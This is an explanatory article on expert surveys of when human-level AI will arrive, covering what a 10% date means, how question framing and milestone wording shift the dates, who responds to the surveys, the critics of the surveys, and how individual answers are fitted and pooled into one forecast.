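# Expert surveys of AI arrival dates: what a 10% date implies for preparation time

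## What is a 10% date for human-level AI?

Expert surveys of AI arrival dates ask researchers to estimate when artificial intelligence will match or exceed human workers. The best-known ones ask for probabilities instead of a single year, and their organisers report the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. These years matter for public policy and safety research because they are one measure of how long people have to prepare for advanced AI. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

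In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in that year's survey round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, combines their answers into a single forecast of when machines working without help will outperform people at every possible task. If science continues undisrupted, the forecast gives a 10% chance of this by 2027, which is the 10% date, and a 50% chance by 2047, which is the median date.

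### Reading the 10%, 50% and 90% points

Both years are points on the same arrival-date distribution, a curve that gives the probability that AI will have reached a given milestone by each future year. If F is this curve, then F(2035) is the probability of arrival by 2035. F never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2036. Statisticians call this kind of curve a cumulative distribution function, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) explains that it is the usual way to present the ESPAI's timing results. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts estimate the rest of the curve.

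The 10% date is the year in which F, the cumulative probability that human-level AI has arrived, reaches 0.10. The median and 90% dates are the years in which F reaches 0.50 and 0.90. For the 2023 result, F(2027) = 0.10 and F(2047) = 0.50. This leaves a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2027 and 2047, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never.

That last possibility occurs in practice. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 experts from 2012 and 2013, in which respondents could choose "never" instead of a year. Twenty-eight chose it for the 90% point, so they had no 90% date, and two chose it even for the 10% point.

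A forecaster whose 10% date for human-level AI is 2027 thinks there is a 10% chance that it will arrive by the end of that year and a 90% chance that it will not. If 2027 passes without human-level AI, that does not show the forecaster was wrong, because this was the expected outcome. Testing a forecaster requires many forecasts and a check on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a hundred unrelated milestones a 10% date of 2027, about ten should arrive by then.

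A 10% date is also later than the earliest date the forecaster thinks possible, which is the point where F first rises above zero. A forecaster who names 2027 puts the whole 10% at or before that date, so they must think some earlier arrival possible. At AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, the organisers asked about something close to this earliest date when they asked for the earliest time at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to figures that Müller and Bostrom obtained, 5% of the 123 people who answered chose "within 10 years", 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". These answers don't give a 10% date, because each person made a single choice and attached no probability to it.

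The 2027 date comes from a pooled forecast, a single distribution made by taking the average or median of many respondents' distributions. It may not be a date that any particular researcher gave, and a pooled 10% can reflect either broad agreement or a small group who expect human-level AI very soon among colleagues who do not. The date is also conditional. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full assumption, which is that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". For anyone who thinks a large war or a long halt to research is likely, the unconditional date would be later than the survey's. It is unclear whether a deliberate slowdown of AI development would count as a "negative disruption", and respondents may have interpreted the phrase differently.

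The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone is reached in a given year if it has not been reached earlier. Suppose F is 10% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2028. The hazard rate for 2028 is then 2 divided by 90, or about 2.2%, because only the 90% of cases without an earlier arrival remain.

### Why the 10% date draws attention

Reports of these surveys usually feature the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, gives 2047 as the key finding of the 2023 round. The news site VentureBeat also put the 50% chance in its headline, though the first finding in its article was that the chance "could hit 10% in just three years".

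The 10% date can matter for decisions made now, even though most forecasters expect that year to pass without human-level AI. F(t) is the chance that AI has arrived by year t, so it is also the chance that a safeguard which becomes ready only in year t comes too late. A safeguard that is ready by the median date has a 50% chance of being too late, and one that is ready by the 10% date has a 10% chance. A preparation's lead time is the number of years from its start until it works, and preparation time is the number of years from now until preparations must work. In October 2023, the median date was roughly 24 years away and the 10% date roughly four. A law, technical standard or research programme started then with a lead time of ten years would be ready well before the median date but about six years after the 10% date. The 10% date isn't necessarily the right deadline, since a planner may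 have grounds to accept more or less risk of being late.

### What counts as arrival

The meaning of a date depends on the milestone, and the ESPAI uses two. The 2027 and 2047 dates are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

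Under that instruction, an HLMI date is a date for what machines can do. If a machine could do a surgeon's tasks better and at lower cost, those tasks would count even if no hospital had bought the machine and no regulator had approved it. Mass unemployment, or any other effect that depends on firms and governments using the machines, could come years later.

The definition is also demanding because "every task" allows only exceptions like jury service. Systems that fall short of HLMI may still do a great deal, and researchers expect many narrower abilities sooner. Sandkühler and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a large language model (training an existing model further for a particular use). An AI system could also become dangerous before it could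 do every job, so a 10% date for HLMI is not the same as a 10% date for the first system that poses a serious risk.

The other milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the report on the first ESPAI, defined it as the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper described the question as logically similar to the one about HLMI, and both concern what could be built. Respondents gave later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could remain out of reach, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

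### The surveys and their dates

Müller and Bostrom trace polls on the arrival of human-level AI to Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, who reported in 1973 on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". In his graph, 17% of the answers are at 20 years, 19% at 50 years and 25% at more than 50 years. Later polls were often very small. One from 2009 had 21 respondents, all attending a conference on artificial general intelligence, and another from 2011 had 35. The 2011 poll, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, asked for the years in which the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. By January 2015 AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI.

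Müller and Bostrom's own survey drew on four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The survey used the fixed-probabilities framing, in which respondents name a year for each given probability. Its definition of HLMI set a lower bar than the later one because a machine only had to match "a typical human" in most professions. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

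These are medians of individual answers, so half of the respondents who gave a 10% date chose a year before 2022 and half chose a later one. The mean was 2036 because a few people chose years in the distant future and nobody could offset them by choosing years in the past. Although the four groups differed in outlook, their median 10% dates all fell between 2020 and 2024. Their 90% dates ranged from 2065 to 2093.

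The ESPAI surveyed a whole population of published researchers instead of hand-picked groups. In 2016 that population was everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% of those contacted replied. Grace and colleagues combined the fixed-probabilities framing with the fixed-years framing, in which respondents are given time spans (10, 25 and 50 years in the 2016 round) and estimate the probability for each. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 2022 round repeated almost all of the questions. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others had reworded many of them, including the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts treats much of its data as not directly comparable. In 2023 the organisers widened the population from two publication venues to six.

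The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the survey's median dates but not the matching 10% dates.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Milestone | 10% date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | HLMI (most professions) | 2022 | 2040 |
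| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 |
| | | | FAOL | 2036 | 2138 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | HLMI | – | 2059 |
| | | | FAOL | – | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| | | | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | – | 2042 |
| | | | FAOL | – | 2098 |

The respondent numbers are totals for each survey, but only some ESPAI respondents answered any given question. The 2016 dates are converted from numbers of years ahead. Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, while the corresponding figures for FAOL were 20 and 122 years. The 2022 median for HLMI is 2059 in AI Impacts' summary, while the 2023 paper's comparison with that round implies 2060. A dash means that AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 round or Portfolio's account of the 2024 round gave no 10%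 date. We cannot infer the missing dates from the medians, because two curves can cross 50% in the same year and 10% in very different years.

Between the 2016 and 2023 HLMI rows, the median date moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait still fell from nine years to four for the 10% date and from 45 to 24 for the median. A reader who followed only the calendar year of the 10% date might miss this and conclude that researchers had become slightly more cautious.

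The respondents may not be representative of the field. The 2026 review warns that surveys of this kind may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for participation bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. In the 2024 round, only 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

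In October 2026, Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 researchers. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 22.3% of them said artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI more loosely than HLMI, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that any respondent gave, so the poll yields no 10% date to compare with the others.

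The widest gaps in the table are between the two milestones within a single round. In 2023 the 10% date for FAOL was ten years later than for HLMI, and the median was 69 years later. In 2024 the medians were still 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the organisers do not know why the difference is so large, but think the definitions and the way they asked the questions may explain part of it.

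## How do the surveys ask researchers for arrival dates?

The ESPAI asks about two milestones that are nearly the same event, yet their median dates are more than 50 years apart, so the wording and order of the questions need a close look. The 2023 round is the easiest to follow because its organisers published the procedure, questions and anonymised answers.

### One respondent's route through the survey

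Sandkühler and colleagues looked for researchers who had published a paper in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, or the journal JMLR. One paper was enough, so doctoral students qualified as well as senior professors. The team collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. In the earlier 2022 round, they had written to only half of the NeurIPS and ICML researchers because they split the address list with another survey.

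The October 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers kept the description vague to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. But the e-mails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also describes paying respondents. In a pilot, the organisers offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, and the organisers then extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Respondents could take the money as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The organisers estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, and they sent at least four reminders.

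The survey software randomly assigned each researcher either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years framing, which the researcher then kept throughout. It also randomly assigned the milestone, so some people answered about HLMI and others about FAOL. After cleaning, there were 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Because assignment was random, the groups should hold similar opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

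Researchers given the fixed-probabilities version of the HLMI question read the definition, were told to assume that science would continue without disruption, and entered the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-years version entered the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The FAOL question used 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40-year span for HLMI began as a typo in 2016, and the organisers kept it so that later rounds would stay comparable.

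Adamczewski points out that respondents never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to their three numbers. Someone who typed 5, 20 and 50 years couldn't check what those numbers implied for next year or for 2035 and then revise them.

People also typed answers into the text boxes that made no sense as forecasts. Some entered a calendar year, such as 2033, where the question asked for a number of years, and the organisers converted it to 10. Some gave probabilities that fell as the time span grew, which is impossible because the chance of having reached a milestone can't fall over time. Sandkühler and colleagues threw out 555 answers for this reason, about 3% of the 17,793 they had on timing. They recorded "never" as 100 million years. This makes the mean useless for some questions, but the median avoids the problem. The mean wait for a 10% chance of FAOL, for example, is about 508,000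 years.

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that the organisers checked how people understood the questions by having test respondents explain aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were reaching an answer. This can catch confusing wording, but it can't show which of two clear wordings will produce the better forecast, which is the larger problem in this survey.

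### Four 10% dates from one survey

Adamczewski tabulates the 2023 answers before any curve fitting. The answers cover two milestones and two framings, so there are four ways to find when the median respondent put the chance of arrival at 10%.

| Milestone | Framing | Median answer | 10% date | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 2028 | 2 to 20 years |
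| HLMI | Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 2033 | 0% to 50% |
| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years | 2063 | 10 to 100 years |
| FAOL | Fixed years | 10% within 50 years | 2073 | 0% to 60% |

The dates run from about 2028 to about 2073, even though the organisers recruited all the researchers in the same way and in the same month, and assigned them to the questions at random. Anyone who quotes one of these dates as the year when "the median AI researcher sees a 10% chance" of human-level AI is reporting a real survey result, but another of the results may differ from it by up to 45 years.

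The table is easy to read partly because, in both fixed-years rows, the median answer for one of the time spans happened to be exactly 10%. If the median had been 7% at ten years and 15% at twenty, someone would have had to estimate when between the two it reached 10%. For FAOL, the raw answers under the fixed-years framing contain no 50% date, because the median respondent gave only 10% to the longest span offered.

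All four dates are also later than 2027, the pooled 10% date for HLMI, because a minority who expect HLMI very soon can shift an average earlier but have little effect on a median.

The last column shows how much researchers disagree even when they answer the same question. Asked when HLMI would have a 10% chance, 15% of respondents named two years or less, and another 15% named twenty years or more. The fixed-years answers are just as scattered, with the middle 70% of respondents giving HLMI within ten years a chance of anywhere from 0% to 50%.

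### Why the framing matters

The fixed-years framing gives later dates than the fixed-probabilities framing for both milestones, and the gap also appeared before 2023. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave HLMI only a 30% chance of arriving within 40 years. The same pattern appeared for every occupation in that survey. It also appeared in most of the earlier tests that AI Impacts ran on people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so it does not seem to be specific to AI researchers.

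The question format also affects forecasts about single jobs. In 2023, the median fixed-years respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Adamczewski finds that about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or an earlier year for that 50% chance.

Sandkühler and colleagues compared the two groups' fitted curves for HLMI as a whole and found that the wait for a 50% chance was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years. The raw medians at the 10% level were five years and ten. That difference is only five years, but it halves or doubles the time available to a planner.

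Nobody has shown why the two question formats produce different answers. One possible reason is that a person asked to name a year for a 10% chance has to assume that such a year exists, unless they deliberately type "never". A person asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years can simply type 0, and at least half of the respondents did. The listed time spans may also suggest a scale. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may treat 10 years as the "soon" option and hold back some probability for the others, whereas an empty box for the number of years gives no such hint. Both explanations are guesses, and both could be true.

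The organisers deal with the framing effect by asking half of the respondents each way and combining the answers. This keeps one framing from determining the result but does not remove the bias. If one framing captures people's real beliefs and the other distorts them, a date between the two is still wrong. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, and AI Impacts counts them among the most serious limits of its own surveys.

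Framing affects comparisons across time less, provided that the questions stay the same. The median fixed-probabilities respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI 15 years away in the 2016 survey (2031) and five years away in the 2023 survey (2028). In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of HLMI within ten years rose from 1% to 10%. Both groups moved substantially towards earlier arrival, but the pooled 10% date moved two years later over the same period. Even the direction of change can therefore depend on whether one uses the median answer or the average curve.

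The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others drew on a population similar to the ESPAI's, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part, a higher response rate than the ESPAI's in 2023. But Zhang's team had reworded the questions, so a difference between the two surveys' dates could reflect either a real change of opinion or the new wording.

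AI Impacts has also asked for a date indirectly, using a method from the economist Robin Hanson. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years in the pooled HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for FAOL. It may even be too long, since 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The projection is still weak evidence, because human-level performance in one area, such as speech recognition, would leave many other tasks undone, and no one knows what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. The method also does not give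 a 10% date, because each respondent supplies one projection and no probability.

### Why do jobs come out later than tasks?

The 10% date depends far more on the milestone than on the framing. The median 10% date for FAOL is 35 years later than for HLMI under the fixed-probabilities framing, and 40 years later under the fixed-years framing. Different people answered the two questions, so this gap can arise without anyone contradicting themselves. Respondents were assigned at random, which rules out the explanation that more cautious researchers happened to get FAOL. The gap therefore comes from the questions themselves, and Sandkühler and colleagues discuss three differences between them that might produce it.

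One difference is that the HLMI question refers to "tasks" and the FAOL question to "occupations". "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, like transcribing a recording, while an occupation such as "surgeon" brings to mind a person who reassures patients, copes with emergencies and takes the blame when things go wrong.

The two versions also differ in what comes before the question. Respondents with the HLMI version went straight to it, while those with FAOL first estimated when machines could fully do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated dates for that too, before reaching the question about all occupations. In 2023 the most common suggestions for a late occupation were in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers,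 followed by the sciences with 77. Many respondents thus seem to have thought of work similar to their own.

The third difference is that the HLMI question comes with the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. Respondents who expect such a disruption would therefore give later dates for FAOL.

This last explanation would shift the answers in the right direction, but some arithmetic suggests that it is too weak to explain the whole gap. In the fixed-years framing, the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If both questions describe the same event and the no-disruption condition accounts for the whole difference, the chance of 20 years without a major disruption is at most 12.3 divided by 34.7, or about 35%. The researchers would then have to believe that a disruption large enough to delay AI has at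 least about a 65% chance of happening within two decades. It is hard to believe that this is the typical view of people who also expect rapid progress on dozens of other milestones.

The raw answers from 2016 give a little more evidence about the other two explanations. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median date for a 50% chance was 100 years away for automating the last occupations and 90 years away for FAOL. The median dates for 10% and 90% were the same for both, at 50 and 200 years. Many respondents seem to have reused their date for the last occupation when they answered the FAOL question. This is reasonable, since full automation can't happen until the last occupation is automated. Respondents who got the HLMI question didn't have to think of such an occupation, although "every task" logically includes all of its tasks.

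That can't be the full explanation, because part of the gap appears earlier in the sequence of questions. In the same round, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that the work of an AI researcher could be automated within 50 years. The median for HLMI, which covers every task, including an AI researcher's, was 40 years. So people gave a later date for one job than others gave for all tasks, before being asked about the last occupation to be automated. Either the word "occupation" makes automation seem harder, or thinking about any concrete job does.

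To test the explanations separately, a survey could give some respondents the FAOL question without the job questions before it, others the FAOL question with the disruption condition added, and others the HLMI question after they had dated the four occupations. The ESPAI has not reported such an experiment, so the three explanations remain untested as separate causes. In its summary of the 2016 round, AI Impacts attributed the difference to asking people about specific jobs, but the design changed the question order and the word "task" together, so it cannot show which mattered.

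Until someone runs the experiment, readers have to decide how much weight to give each milestone. The HLMI question is simpler, and its earlier median is closer to most other judgment-based forecasts. But the people who answered about FAOL had just spent several minutes thinking about what particular jobs involve, so their answers may deserve more weight. Public discussion has in effect defaulted to HLMI; Adamczewski finds that reports of the survey mention the HLMI results far more often than the FAOL results.

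### Who replies

In 2023, 15% of the researchers the organisers could reach answered at least one question. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in 2024 and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. AI Impacts then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents because it had invited them by mistake, and analysed the remaining 1,580.

These response rates are not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A recent survey of AI researchers with a similar recruitment method got 4%. A low response rate biases the results only when the decision to reply depends on something that also affects the forecast.

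In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents by looking up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up about a tenth of either group. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

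Of these groups, only the researchers from Asia clearly expect different dates. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The gap was larger in 2016, when those who had studied in Asia forecast 30 years and those who had studied in North America forecast 74. Researchers from Asia reply less often, so the published dates are probably a little too late. About 39% of the 2023 respondents with a known region had studied in Asia. If their true share of the invited population was nearer 46%, as the lower response rate implies, weighting them by that share would move the forecast by less than a year.

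Citations and years in the field had no significant effect on HLMI dates. But the comparison by citations had only 53 to 63 people in each group, and answers varied so widely that a real difference of several years could easily go undetected.

Staff at the leading AI companies are harder to include, because those who no longer publish at the six venues never enter the list of names and so never receive an invitation or a reminder. The lookup of non-respondents misses them too, because it covers only people who were invited. Their absence probably also makes the published dates too late. Portfolio notes that in another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The ESPAI has too little information on ordinary researchers at those companies to tell whether they share their employers' expectations.

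### The critics and Grace's replies

After the 2023 results came out, several researchers said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already fear that AI will destroy humanity, and he objected to those that told respondents to assume HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen.

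Most of this concerns the questions about extinction, not the ones about dates. A respondent who doubts that anyone will ever build HLMI can say so in the timing question by typing "never" or a probability of zero. Dietterich's refusal still matters for the dates, because his opinions kept him from taking part. If researchers who find talk of human-level AI far-fetched tend to decline, the dates given by those who do respond will be too early.

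Grace accepts that some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions, but thinks this is rare. In the FAQ she mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals, and she doubts the true figure is that high. Even 10% would change the median little. If 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 didn't respond because they expected very late dates, and the rest resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 55th percentile of the answers collected. But the 10% figure comes from a poll too small to be very reliable.

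The evidence is firmer for people who started the survey. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, having seen at most the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone gave up in protest halfway through. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The most often skipped question was about the date for automating AI researchers, and 90% answered it.

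AI Impacts also reports that respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence against the charge that worried researchers produced the headline risk figure, but Grace offers no such comparison for arrival dates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, too few to have dominated the median, though they could have more influence on the pooled 10% date.

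Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues used to select invitees exclude the main conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. She also suspected that busy, senior people would ignore an e-mail from strangers, as she had done herself, and the citation figures support this. The evidence on whether the choice of venues matters is only indirect. When the organisers added four venues in 2023, the median HLMI date differed by about three months between people who had published only at the new venues and people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. For FAOL the difference was about six years. The choice among technical venues therefore seems to matter little for HLMI. Researchers who specialise in AI ethics may differ more, but nobody has asked enough of them the same questions to tell.

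The other complaint was about funding. Open Philanthropy, which has ties to the effective altruism movement and its concern about catastrophic risks from AI, helped pay for the survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in the field were uneasy about the movement's influence. Grace replies that funding for this sort of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. In 2022 she also sent invitations with different logos, including that of an organisation well known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. She adds that this was not a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

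Dietterich's broadest objection is that few respondents analyse the questions carefully before answering, and the survey does not require them to justify their answers. Grace largely agrees. She describes the answers as rough estimates and lists their inconsistency across framings first among the survey's weaknesses. She defends the survey by arguing that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guess. This argument supports consulting the survey, but it does not help in choosing between 2028 and 2073.

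## How do thousands of answers become one 10% date?

The published 10% dates from the 2023 survey are earlier than the median respondents' dates, by at least a year for HLMI and at least 26 years for FAOL. Both sets of dates come from the same people's answers, so the difference must come from the calculation that combines those answers into a single curve.

### Fitting a curve to each person

Grace and colleagues introduced the method for the 2016 round, and the 2022 and 2023 results rest on it too. The analysts start with one respondent's three points. Take someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023. The analysts look for a smooth curve G that passes as close as possible to these points, meaning the one that makes this sum smallest:

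(0.10 − G(5))² + (0.50 − G(20))² + (0.90 − G(50))²

This is least-squares fitting. The candidates for G are gamma curves, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Each starts at zero on the day of the survey, never falls, and approaches 100%. Two numbers determine each curve. The scale stretches it along the time axis, and the shape sets how slow the start is compared with the finish.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, its shape and its scale, so it generally can't match three points exactly. Suppose a respondent puts the 10% point at 5 years and the 50% point at 20. The ratio between those dates fixes the shape, and the dates themselves then fix the scale. The resulting curve reaches 90% at about 53 years. The median answers happen to come very close to that. But if a respondent gives the same first two dates and puts the 90% point at 150 years, no gamma curve passes through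 all three points.

When a curve can't fit all the points, least squares tends to produce one that misses the 10% or the 90% point. Because probabilities stay between 0% and 100%, a curve can run at most 10 percentage points below the 10% point or above the 90% point. It can miss the 50% point by much more, so the smallest sum of squared errors often comes from a curve that fits the middle point and one end point but not the other.

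Adamczewski found this pattern in the fits for the 2023 survey. The typical fit was acceptable, but in some of the worst ones the curve went exactly through two points and missed the third completely. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns a one-in-ten chance of non-arrival into one in 5,000. For another respondent, the odds at the 10% point were off by a factor of 13. If that curve ran below the point, as the reasoning above suggests, a stated 10% became less than 1%.

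Adamczewski argues that the analysts should have measured the misfit with log loss instead of squared error. If p is the stated probability and q is the one on the curve, the log loss is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], summed over the respondent's three points. It penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily than squared error does. Changing a stated 90% to 99.98% is about as bad as changing 50% to 60% under squared error, but about as bad as changing 50% to 90% under log loss. He also built flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points.

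None of this changes the pooled curve much. Squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, but most of its other fits are close to the log-loss fits. Flexible curves and other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution, also make little difference after pooling. Adamczewski writes that he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

Very early dates need particular care because the fixed-years respondents gave no probability for any time sooner than ten years ahead, and 2027 was only four years ahead. Their contribution to the 2027 figure therefore comes entirely from the part of the fitted curve between zero on the survey date and their first answer. Someone who gave a 10% chance within ten years and 50% within forty would get a gamma curve with about 3% by 2027, but might have said 1% or 8% if asked about that year.

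### Averaging the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, the analysts average the probabilities year by year. With n respondents, the pooled forecast is

F(t) = [G₁(t) + G₂(t) + … + Gₙ(t)] / n

and the pooled 10% date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.10. Both framings go into the average because, as Grace and colleagues explain, earlier research on forecasting gives no clear guidance on which is more accurate.

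Suppose five respondents give the following chances that a milestone will arrive by some year: 60%, 5%, 1%, 0% and 0%. The mean is 13.2%, so a forecast that averages the answers has passed its 10% date by that year. The median is 1%. No respondent gave an answer near 13%. The 60% answer accounts for 12 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, and the other four answers average only 1.5%.

A pooled 10% can come from a confident minority. The mean is 10% if every respondent says 10%, but also if a fifth say 50% and the rest say 0%, or if a tenth say 100% and the rest say 0%. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show that most researchers think the chance is about one in ten, though someone who reads "researchers see a 10% chance by 2037" will probably think so.

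The raw FAOL answers resemble the five-person example. In the fixed-years group, the mean chance of FAOL within 10 years was 6% and the median was 0%. Within 20 years, the mean was 12.3% and the median was 2%. A straight line between the two means crosses 10% after about 16 years, or around 2039. The median doesn't reach 10% until the 50-year question, or 2073. With the same people, question and framing, using the median instead of the mean makes the 10% date more than three decades later.

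The gap between the mean and the median is smaller for HLMI. The fixed-years group gave a mean chance of 18.3% within ten years and a median of 10%. But at least 15% of that group answered 50% or more, and those answers alone account for at least 7.5 of the mean's 18.3 percentage points.

Adamczewski compared the mean and median curves for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations in the survey. In every case, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so the median gives later dates for low probabilities. His histograms of the FAOL answers show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean up. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2500, most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived, and the few who doubt it pull the mean down. The HLMI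 answers are skewed in the same way but never form two clusters.

The curves for HLMI cross fairly near the middle, so the pooling rule has little effect on the headline median date but a much larger effect on the 10% date.

### What Adamczewski changed

In December 2024, AI Impacts announced Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, along with new open-source code. The earlier analysis had depended on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski used the new code to test the original choices and proposed four changes: fitting flexible curves, using the median instead of the mean, merging HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, and showing how widely respondents disagree.

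| Pooled forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

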